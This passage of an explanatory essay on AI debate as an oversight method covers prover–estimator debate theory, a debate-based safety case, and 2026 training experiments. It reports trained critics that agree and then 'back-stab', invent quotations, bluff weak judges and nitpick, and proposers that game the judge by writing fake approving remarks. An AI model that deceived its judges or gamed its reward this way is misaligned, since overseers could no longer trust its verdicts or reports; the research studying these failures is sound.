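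In a small made-up case, there is only one split, into ten subclaims, and ρ is 2. The starting payment is 0.25, the stake after the split is 0.5, and the stake at the judge's verdict is 1.

In the first example, a true claim is supported by ten true subclaims, any six of which would establish it. An honest estimator assigns the claim a probability of 100%, so the prover receives 0.25 and there are no errors to exploit.

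Now suppose the estimator behaves like an empty objector and gives the same claim 0%. The prover loses the starting payment and says "too low". To stay consistent, the estimator has to maintain that at least five of the ten subclaims are false. The least risky way to do this is to give each one 50%. The prover then picks any subclaim, says "too low" again, and collects 0.5 when the judge finds it true. If the estimator instead admits after the split that all ten subclaims are true, it contradicts its original 0%, and the prover collects 0.5 for the inconsistency.

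The next example is an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. The claim is true only if all ten are true. Exactly one is false, so the claim is false, but nobody knows which subclaim is wrong. The estimator assigns a probability of 0% to the claim and 90% to each subclaim. If the prover picks a subclaim and says its probability is "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. Under a rule of "name the flaw or concede", a critic who guessed would lose 90% of the time.

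Finally, suppose the claim depends on all ten subclaims, and all ten are true. A dishonest estimator can still give the claim 0% and each subclaim 90%, as though one subclaim were false but nobody knew which. The prover correctly says "too low" about one subclaim's estimate, but it collects only 0.1.

| Prover's argument | Estimator's probability for the claim | Prover's average payment |
|---|---|---|
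| Sound, any six of ten subclaims enough | 100% | 0.25 |
| Sound, any six of ten subclaims enough | 0% | 0.50 |
| Flawed, all ten subclaims needed | 0% | 0 |
| Sound, all ten subclaims needed | 0% | 0.10 |

The last two rewards are close, and each further split brings them closer. After two splits, each into ten subclaims that must all hold, the estimator's false doubt about the chosen subclaim is only 1%. The protocol avoids rewarding the obfuscator, but it also gives very little to an honest prover whose argument has the same structure.

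### The theorem and the arguments it leaves out

The main theorem has two parts. First, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and can split the claim in a *stable* way, it has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average (0.25 in the example) against any estimator, however powerful, where d is the number of splitting rounds. Second, for any prover there is an estimator, using only moderately more computing power, that limits the prover's average payment to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. In the example, a prover that is right 80% of the time would earn at most about 0.20 against that estimator, so it could earn more by becoming more accurate.

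The estimator does this without finding the flaw, because it only has to give probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct these probabilities by starting with a guess, looking for any way the prover could profit from it, making a small correction and repeating. They prove that this ends after a limited number of corrections, but each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could actually run the procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but leaves open whether training would find one. Their bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor that is about a billion for ten subclaims, which is why they assume that the prover splits each claim into only a few.

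Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If ρ is 2 and each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a 2% chance of changing. An argument that has ten true subclaims and needs only six of them meets this condition. One that needs all ten does not, because if the errors never coincide, a 1% chance of error in each adds up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails.

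Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies do, the claim survives critical flaws in up to a sixth of all the studies, and ρ is 4. But if only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single mistake reverses the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

So the honest arguments that fail the condition are the ones that depend on every step. Most mathematical proofs are like this, as is a line-by-line argument that a payments program never loses money. Designers could allow such arguments by setting ρ as high as the number of subclaims, but the reward for honesty would then be so small that training would need about as many debates as there are final statements to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject unstable arguments because the protocol can't distinguish true ones from false ones. They suggest that debaters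 might prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check and use prover–estimator debate for the rest. For software, they suggest that the prover supply enough tests that the case doesn't depend on any one of them.

How much this solves depends on how one understood the problem. Commenting on the 2025 version, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it resolved the examples in her original account. She had always seen the problem as distinguishing certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, replied that the new result should still be a significant change for most people who knew about the problem. Both points seem fair. The protocol removes the advantage of obfuscation without requiring an impossible search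 from the estimator, which improves on having a judge ignore long arguments, but it doesn't make debate work for the large step-by-step arguments it was originally meant to handle.

Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that a prover can make an argument stable by collecting enough independent evidence for it, since a few errors won't overturn the majority. The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten tests of the payments program that all use the same faulty clock would look like ten independent pieces of evidence, but the one fault would make them all unreliable.

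### When guessing is the right strategy

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen and the three co-authors who corrected the theorem, have since proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable problem. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If its opponent correctly objects that the conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

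In the example of the studies, suppose a prover claims that two-thirds of the published papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least a sixth of all the papers are then falsely counted as supporting it. An opponent who doesn't know which ones they are can pick at random from the papers said to support the conclusion, and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. With three levels of splitting, the chance of catching the lie in one debate is at least 1 in 64.

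The opponent here should guess at one point after another, even though doing so makes an honest critic look evasive in an ordinary debate. Failed guesses are informative because the judge knows how often a guess should succeed if the argument is false. Suppose the prover wins 300 separate debates about the same claim. If the claim were false and each debate had a 1 in 64 chance of exposing it, the prover would have had less than a 1% chance of winning them all. With the argument that has 1,024 final statements, each random guess has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so a dishonest prover would survive 300 debates about 75% of the time.

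This protocol's guarantees are stronger in other ways. They apply to each question, whereas prover–estimator debate guarantees good results only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so training has to let the estimator adapt each time the prover changes.

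The limit on delicate arguments remains. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using a person's answers to questions but no information about how the person reaches them. Every earlier theoretical model of debate made this assumption. A better protocol would have to use a further fact about the judge or the debaters, and nobody has found a suitable one.

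### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the 2025 version of prover–estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend the claim that a given answer was correct. In most of the work, both debaters were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

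Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates, training it to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts. They updated the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

Neither debater clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and it hardly behaved differently from the original model. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models had similar results. The larger run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

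A debate from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it was given the passage. Subclaims this poor can't test a protocol that relies on splitting a claim into parts that support it.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their strong conclusion that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. The prover received at most 20 updates, one every fifth round over 100 rounds of training, and they list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They also describe debaters settling into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed.

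The experiment shows that basing rewards on the theory is not enough to make small models learn, and that the prover may need to know how to split claims sensibly before this training starts. It provides no evidence about obfuscation, because the debates had only a few levels and Guan and Hou neither planted hidden flaws nor measured whether the prover was hiding any. They recommend testing for obfuscation only after the basic training works.

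### The place of this problem in a safety case

A safety case is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Its key assumptions include the absence of obfuscated arguments.

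The sketch depends on showing that an agent that is good at debate will mostly give correct answers. Nobody can check this directly because the agent's work is too hard to verify. Buhl and colleagues instead imagine a process that would construct every argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on every branch. They assume this process would usually reach the truth, although it would take far too much computation to run. The developer then has to prove that training through debate gives nearly the same answers with a practical amount of computation.

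Obfuscated arguments are the main way this could fail. The imagined process would examine all 1,024 final statements and find the false one, but a real debate would probably miss it and reward the wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a proof that the chosen protocol avoids this problem, and they expected prover–estimator debate to provide one. Chen, Li and Xun have since corrected the theorem, so a developer would now have to use the revised proof.

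Even with that proof, the sketch needs evidence of stability, which Buhl and colleagues left blank. They argue that instability would make the agent less useful but not less safe, since the protocol would return no answer to questions that lack a stable argument. That could exclude a lot of research. A scientist's sense of which experiment to run next may come from having seen many experiments, and may be hard to turn into a step-by-step argument, let alone one that holds despite several errors.

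If judges in the imagined process see only the ends of the branches, a debater could give the same term different meanings in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "displacement", and no judge would see the two uses together. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination prevents this, but that prover–estimator debate does not include it. They hope a later protocol can combine cross-examination with prover–estimator debate.

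## What critics learn when they are trained to win

Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on debate training producing a model that gives correct answers. That is less certain if the critic can win without being right. A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer might learn to find real faults, or it might learn to sound alarming whether or not one exists. In July and August 2026, three teams published experiments that bear on which it learns.

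In an earlier experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama model to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Julian Michael reported in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, and that no other method the team tested had a significant effect like this. But the experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so the training could not show whether a model learns to give better answers. In the 2026 experiments, the proposer wrote its own answer, and the judge could see everything needed to check that answer.

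### Agreeing first and attacking last

In one of the July experiments, a small team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In the shorter debates, the proposer gave a solution and the critic criticised it. In the longer ones, the proposer then replied and the critic made a final statement. The judge was usually Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, but in some runs it was Qwen itself. After each batch of debates, reinforcement learning adjusted the debaters to make rewarded behaviour more likely, but the judge was not trained.

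For comparison, the team trained two proposers without a critic, rewarding one for convincing the judge and the other for matching the known answer. With Llama as judge, both kinds of debate produced a more accurate proposer than training with the judge alone, but a less accurate one than training on known answers. With Qwen as judge, all the methods had similar results, probably because Qwen could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly. This ranking is tentative because the team plotted only one run of each method and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the judge-only ones.

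The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof regardless of its content. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the final statement. The team called this a "back-stab" strategy. It works because the proposer has to write its rebuttal before the critic attacks, so the judge reads an attack that nobody has answered.

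After about 50 training steps, the Llama judge's verdicts in the longer debates became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The Qwen judge also became less accurate, but more slowly and less severely. The proposer still kept getting more accurate. Kenton and colleagues summarise the result as accuracy increasing while reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting errors in how it is given) got worse.

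### How a worse judge can train a better proposer

These two trends are compatible because the training compares a proposer's attempts at the same problem with one another. For each problem, the team ran eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each one, so only the differences affect what the proposer learns. If the critic's harsh language lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, it doesn't change what the proposer learns.

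Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 85% of the proposer's solutions are correct, and that a critic's new style of attack makes the judge 60 percentage points less likely to accept any solution.

| | Before the critic learns to attack everything | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 70% | 10% |
| Advantage of being correct | 20 points | 20 points |
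| Verdicts that are right | 81% | 39% |

A correct solution still earns 0.2 more than a wrong one on average, so the proposer has the same incentive to be correct. Arcadia Alignment makes the general point that the proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, as long as the verdicts are informative on average. But a critic that is tolerable in training could still be useless for reaching verdicts, because a manager who relied on this judge to decide which programs to run would now reject 70% of the good ones.

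Training fails if the judge rejects everything, because all eight rewards are then zero and the proposer learns nothing. It also fails if the critic's attacks work better on correct solutions than on wrong ones, perhaps because a careful solution gives the critic more to dispute. In that case, the proposer learns to produce wrong solutions. Nobody in the Qwen experiment reported either outcome, but the drop in the judge's accuracy doesn't by itself show how close training came to them.

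### Nitpicks and word limits

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment, in which the judge was steadier. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

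Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit the judge. It began writing approving remarks in its solutions as though it were the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of solutions.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile during the day, and a secretary types from the top of the pile whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is finished, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it after typing some of the others. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The solution also included a claim that the critic couldn't find flaws, although there was no critic. The judge repeated the proposer's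 reasoning and accepted the answer.

Adding a critic stopped the proposer from developing these habits. Its accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a proposer trained with the judge alone and 77.3% for one rewarded for matching the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. More importantly, the judge-only proposer got worse as training continued past its peak, while the debate-trained one stayed near its best. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

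The two-point difference is less certain. Kenton and colleagues give debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate and used half of each batch to improve the proposer's solutions. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seed, so some of debate's steadiness may have come from these gentler training settings.

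The critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to nitpick the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number should be real or complex.

The nitpicks seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but even one vote earned the critic 0.125. A nitpick was therefore worth making if a concession would have led to a unanimous vote for the proposer. The reward did not penalize a failed objection more than an honest concession.

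Kenton and colleagues tried to prevent this by calling the critic an "Honest Broker" in its prompt, telling it to confirm correct solutions, and saying that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of its role. In another prompt, they asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. Untrained critics largely follow such instructions. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, for example, they agreed with most correct answers. But an instruction seems to lose its effect once training repeatedly rewards the critic for ignoring it.

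Limiting the length of the critic's statements did work. In preliminary runs without a limit, the statements grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues' post on the experiment adds that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a larger penalty the further a critique ran over, and left the critic's hidden reasoning unlimited. Accuracy remained stable under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated.

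A good objection can be as short as a hundred words. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression. It worked out a lower limit for one quantity, assumed the quantity could reach it, and got an answer of about 15.86. The critic pointed out that at this limit an equation would have only one real solution, but the problem required three. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97.

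The same limit allows spurious objections. In one example, the proposer had to find the values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4, and showed separately that 1 did not work. The critic said that this check contradicted the proposer's logic and that the proposer hadn't ruled out other values. The judge reworked the algebra and accepted the solution.

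It is a little surprising that a word limit helps so much, since raising a doubt usually takes fewer words than removing it. But the limit here did not apply to the original solution, so the proposer could use as much space as it needed to answer doubts in advance. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, however, and Kenton and colleagues worry that their limit stops the judge from learning about some of these errors.

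### Bluffing a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve a problem itself, and the critic's behaviour became much worse. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the question, instead of criticising the mathematics. It put these accusations in bold and capital letters, and they easily swayed the judge. Most of its valid objections concerned copying mistakes, which are among the easiest faults to demonstrate to a judge that can't do the mathematics.

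These bluffs should be easy to expose, because anyone can compare a quotation with the original, but the proposer had no chance to reply in the two-turn debates. When Kenton and colleagues gave it a rebuttal, the weakened judge's verdicts deteriorated less, and the proposer became more accurate. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the extra turn.

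In one of these debates, the proposer correctly solved a problem about two numbers. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative and the conclusions the proposer had drawn from it, without alleging an error. This is close to saying "you have not ruled out a mistake here", and one of the critic's prompts recommended it for cases where the critic couldn't find a fault. The proposer replied by restating the derivative and explaining what its sign meant, and the judge accepted the solution.

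Elasky and colleagues saw little of this benefit in debates between untrained models, where speeches after the critic's first one hardly changed most judges' verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about that experiment, warns against concluding that rebuttals have no value in training. The two results are consistent if rebuttals mainly help when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect bluffing without them.

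The proposer used its rebuttals to correct the record, but it too learned to write in bold and capitals and to accuse the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the improvement a tentative positive sign for longer debates, but say they had not hoped for these behaviours.

### Two advantages of speaking last

A critic that speaks last can tailor its attack to the solution, whereas the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand whatever attack comes. The critic can also say things that the proposer has no chance to answer. Giving the proposer a rebuttal removes only this second advantage, and the critic regains it if it speaks again.

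The Qwen team blamed the spurious critiques on this last-mover advantage and on a reward that gave the critic no reason to be honest. They suggested penalizing spurious critiques or using simultaneous closing statements. The back-stab is good evidence that the critic learned to use its position, since the proposer could have replied if the same attack had come one turn earlier.

The critic's speaking last doesn't alone explain why the judge got worse. The critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment, and the normal judge remained steady as long as the critiques were short. The benefit of the rebuttal doesn't settle the question either, because the extra turn gave the proposer the last word and also gave the judge more information about the solution. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding another critic turn after the rebuttal and keeping everything else the same. Neither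 team reported that comparison with a word-limited critic.

### Selecting critiques instead of training critics

Training runs are expensive, and it is hard to tell which debater's improvement caused a change, so Arcadia Alignment used *best-of-n selection* instead. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, for the longest debates, 20 rebuttals to every critique. That came to more than 50,000 responses per question and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" became the proposer's score.

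To imitate a proposer that has learned to win, the researchers draw n solutions at random and keep the one with the highest score. With 50 possible solutions, a single draw has a 2% chance of being the highest-scoring one, and ten draws have an 18% chance of including it. For the critic, they keep the critique that most lowers the proposer's score. They can raise n separately for either debater and check whether the selected solutions are correct more often.

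They tested 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

| Task | Selecting solutions by the judge alone | Adding a critique | Adding a rebuttal | Better than giving the proposer more thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Accuracy fell as selection got stronger | Accuracy rose | Rose further | Yes |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Rose further | Rose further | Yes |
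| Formal proofs (miniF2F, in the language Lean) | The judge accepted more wrong proofs | Accuracy rose | Fell | No |

A longer debate also uses more computation, so the last column compares debate with letting the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate was more useful on the programming questions and puzzles, but extra thinking was more useful on the proofs. On the proofs, rebuttals also raised the proposer's chance of winning while making its selected proofs less accurate, so the proposer was probably defending bad proofs successfully. It is odd to judge a Lean proof by argument when a computer can check it exactly, but the result is a useful warning that a reply doesn't always favour the truth.

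Best-of-n selection is a limited model of what critics learn because it works on each question separately and can choose only among responses that the untrained model already produces. A critic trained with reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every question and use it constantly. Kenton and colleagues found that learning to convince a judge transferred to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. The Qwen critic's all-purpose condemnation is a trick of this kind, and Arcadia Alignment's method could easily have missed it.

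### A persuasive critique with the wrong number

One of Arcadia Alignment's programming examples shows what selection rewards. The task is to find how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a network with several arms. Sonnet guessed the wrong formula from the sample in the question.

In a weak critique, the critic tried the formula on small networks and each time decided it gave the right value "accidentally". It then claimed the formula must fail for larger ones. The judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In the strongest critique, the critic tried a network with a centre and two outer points, and said the true average was 4 steps but the formula gave 6. The proposer's score fell to zero.

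Arcadia Alignment describes this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that network. But the true average is 5, not 4, because the first step reaches one outer point and the walk then needs another four steps on average to reach the other. The critic in the weak critique had tried the same network and calculated 6, so it had a real counterexample and dismissed it. The winning critique was more useful because it gave a specific case that the judge could have checked. But the judge evidently didn't check the arithmetic, and it would presumably have accepted a specific number just as readily if the formula had been correct.

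Arcadia Alignment observed in transcripts that false alarms make the judge distrust a real flaw raised later, but it did not measure the effect. This matters for training because a critic that expects such distrust has a reason to withhold its doubts until it has found its best objection, and never to admit that an objection has failed.

### Whether the critic needs training

The two larger experiments gave conflicting results on whether training the critic helps. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, an ordinary critic that was simply told to attack provided nearly all the benefit, and selecting its most effective critiques did not significantly change the proposer's overall accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer.

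Part of the explanation may be how the two teams used an ordinary critic. Arcadia Alignment scored a solution by its average result against many critiques, while DeepMind's training rewarded a solution based on votes on a single exchange. An average over 50 ordinary critiques is much more reliable than a score from one, so Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic had an advantage that a critic in an ordinary training run would lack. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique had little effect except in programming debates with rebuttals.

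The other difference is how long the proposer has to adapt to the critic. A proposer that trains for many steps against a fixed critic can learn which faults that critic overlooks, just as it can learn the weaknesses of a fixed judge. Selecting the best of ten solutions gives it little opportunity to do this. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that critic training might start to help only once the proposer begins to exploit the ordinary critic.

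Neither result is strong enough to rule out the other. Kenton and colleagues gave no figures for their fixed critics, which were separate models. Arcadia Alignment's estimates became noisier as selection got stronger, so its method could not detect a small benefit. Stronger selection helped on five of its ten programming questions, because it found critiques with working counterexamples, and did harm on another, because no critique contained one. The Qwen team did not test a fixed critic. An ordinary critic is probably enough for short training runs, and long ones probably require a critic that can adapt, but nobody has shown this in a single experiment.

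Training may also give a critic little incentive to get better at finding faults. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so, while one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The model could evidently learn to recognise wrong solutions, but had trouble using that ability to change the judge's verdict. In the main experiment, the critic did not improve noticeably after about the first quarter of training.

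### Why one judge got worse and another held steady

Length is the best-supported explanation, because Kenton and colleagues saw, within their own experiment, that the judge failed when critiques could be any length and remained steady when length was limited. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, per turn, and had two turns in the longer debates. However, the DeepMind runs without a limit were preliminary, and no team has added a 100-word limit to the Qwen debates to see whether the judge performs better.

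Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the task. They point out that Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and think this is why the other team restricted its reasoning. When nearly every solution is correct, an honest critic seldom has anything to report, so a critic can win often only by making empty attacks. However, the DeepMind proposer also got about three-quarters of its problems right in the end, so its critic had a real fault to find in only about a quarter of them, and it did turn to nitpicking. Difficulty may affect how tempting spurious objections are, but it can't be the whole reason one judge resisted them.

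The judge's strength probably matters too. Llama deteriorated faster than Qwen in the same experiment, and the weakened Gemini judge deteriorated faster than the normal one. But a more capable judge isn't always safer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after it read debates between untrained models, although the drop was not statistically significant. The judge's habits also matter. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only judges who treated a critique as a claim to check, and the normal Gemini judge worked through the solution step by step.

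Some of the disagreement may come from how the teams measured the judge. The Qwen team counted how often its verdicts were right. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient depends less than the share of right verdicts does on how many solutions are correct. For the made-up judge in the table above, the share of right verdicts falls from 81% to 39%, while the coefficient falls only from 0.21 to 0.16. Comparing the two experiments properly would require both measures for both judges.

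### Serial objections in the transcripts

These experiments provide good evidence that trained critics make spurious objections and delay an attack when delaying helps them win, but almost no evidence about serial objections. In the DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment debates, the critic spoke only once, so it could not respond to a refutation. In the longer Qwen debates, the critic spoke twice, but the back-stabbing critic made no objection in its first turn, so the proposer had nothing to refute.

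Even when a Qwen critic did object in both turns, the team did not report whether the second objection was new, repeated the first or answered the rebuttal. They published transcripts for 20 problems at six stages of training, so someone could count how often each happened. But two turns are too few to show whether a critic keeps changing its objection for as long as the rules allow.

The closest thing to a series of objections appears within single critiques by Arcadia Alignment's untrained critics. One incorrect program searched for the cheapest combination of two kinds of machine. In the strongest critique, the critic claimed to have found three flaws. It conceded that the range in the second was correct in isolation, and under the third it gave a numerical example where it said the search worked. It then worked through a "concrete failing case" and decided that the program got this right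 too. It ended by saying that a case with more steps could go wrong.

Like the payments critic, this critic dropped one specific complaint after another but never gave up its conclusion. But its prompt forbade it from conceding, its conclusion happened to be true, and it refuted its own complaints without any rebuttal from the proposer. The critique therefore shows that a model can produce a series of objections like this when told not to concede, but not that training makes such series more common or that they win debates.

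### The case for a dishonest critic

Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies because they discard its statements at deployment. They also argue in their post that an answer should face the strongest possible attack, and that a one-sided critic is conservative because it forces the proposer to write a solution convincing enough to survive any attack. If the solution contains a fault, an aggressive critic has a strong incentive to find it, because a real fault will usually make the most effective argument.

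One of their tests supports this view. They prompted the critic to always lead the weakened judge to the wrong conclusion, and the proposer to give wrong answers. The critic made up arithmetic errors throughout, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debates, but the proposer learned to ignore its prompt and reached roughly the same peak accuracy. The Qwen proposer also improved despite its critic. In both cases, correct answers apparently kept some advantage over wrong ones even with the critic's lies.

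That advantage is not guaranteed, since it collapsed without word limits. Adding them restored it, but the limits needed to restrain a dishonest critic also restrict an honest one, even when the training works. On tasks such as writing a research plan, developers would have no answer key for checking whether the advantage had disappeared. They might notice only that the proposer was winning more or fewer debates, which can happen whether its answers are getting better or worse.

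The critic's training also puts the proposer at risk, because the same model plays both roles. Kenton and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking partly because other research has found that it can lead to wider misbehaviour. A critic that wins with invented quotations is also hacking its reward, and what it learns changes the model that will later be deployed as the proposer. The proposer's first answers did not become deceptive the way the judge-only proposer's did. That is reassuring, but Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and have not reported whether the trained model lies more readily in other situations. Training two separate models would reduce this risk but would need about twice the memory.

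The defence also applies only if developers discard the critic. In the same post, Kenton and colleagues suggest sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. Developers would then rely on the critic's statements, and a critic that condemns everything could not warn them, because it would object whether or not anything was wrong. A company could reasonably use such a critic to train the model that writes its payments program, but the manager who has to approve the program would need a different critic.

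## Keeping a record of what each debater is committed to

Even with a more honest critic, the manager has to remember what happened to each objection. That is easy with three objections, but a long debate may contain dozens. The human judges in Barnes and colleagues' physics debates lost track of which ones a debater had dealt with. With a written record, a critic could still drop a refuted objection and raise another, but the judge would see the refuted one listed above it.

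### The tracking procedure

After each turn, a tracker, which could be a person or a separate AI model, would do the following.

1. Split the turn into single claims.
2. Compare each claim with the earlier ones, and decide whether it is new, repeats one of them or contradicts one.
3. Update the speaker's commitment store.
4. For each new objection, write down what would settle it, before the other side replies.
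5. Mark each objection as open, answered, conceded or withdrawn.
6. Show the judge the record, with the debater's exact words beside each entry.

For the payments program, the record after three rounds might look like this.

| Critic's objection | What would settle it, fixed when raised | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transfers may overwrite each other | Whether a lock makes each transfer wait for the one before | The judge checked the lock, and it does | Answered |
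| Rounding errors may add up | Whether the program stores whole cents and only adds and subtracts | The judge checked, and it does | Answered |
| The program may read balances from a stale cache | Whether any line reads a balance from temporary memory | Nobody has looked | Open |

The manager still doesn't know whether the code is safe, but she knows what to check next. "Answered" should mean that someone has carried out the check and the proposer has passed it. If the proposer has only said that there is a lock, the objection is still open.

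Setting the test in advance lets the judge see when the critic shifts the goalposts. If the critic sees the lock and then demands a mathematical proof, the judge can compare the new demand with the recorded one. If the critic gives a good reason for the change, the tracker should add the new test and the reason, and keep the old test.

The proposer's claims need tests too. For "Transfers do not change the total", the test could be to stop all transfers and add up the accounts. If money is missing, the tracker marks the claim as failed and records any later defence, such as one that relies on the nightly repair job, as a new claim. Kenton and colleagues similarly fixed the test for judges who saw a solution without a critic, telling them to decide solely on whether the original solution was correct.

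Researchers have built parts of this procedure into earlier dialogue systems. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game of 1995 models the stage of a civil case in which the parties work out what they disagree about. It sorts their moves into open, conceded and denied, so the court has to try only what remains in dispute. Elizabeth Black and Anthony Hunter's system includes a "question store", a list of the premises that the speakers still have to prove.

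*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) gives an example of why a list of open points is useful. Three doctors are discussing a patient, and two of them want to finish. The third objects that nobody has responded to a suggestion to test for T3, a thyroid hormone, so they discuss the test before closing. Requiring everyone to agree to close works here because all three want the right diagnosis, but a debate might never end if a serial objector had to agree.

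### Who is ahead when nobody gives in

Prakken (2005) observed in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* that a debater "may avoid losing simply by never giving in". His solution was to work out who is ahead after every move, whether or not anyone has conceded. Each move that attacks the other side's position is either "in" or "out". A move that nobody has replied to is in. It goes out if it has an attacking reply that is in, and it comes back in once all the attacks on it are out. Conceding a move also leaves it in. The proposer is ahead as long as its opening claim is in.

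In the payments debate, the timing objection puts the proposer's claim out. The reply about the lock puts that objection out, so the claim comes back in. The rounding objection also puts the claim out until the proposer answers it. The stale cache objection then puts the claim out again, and if the debate stops there, the critic wins.

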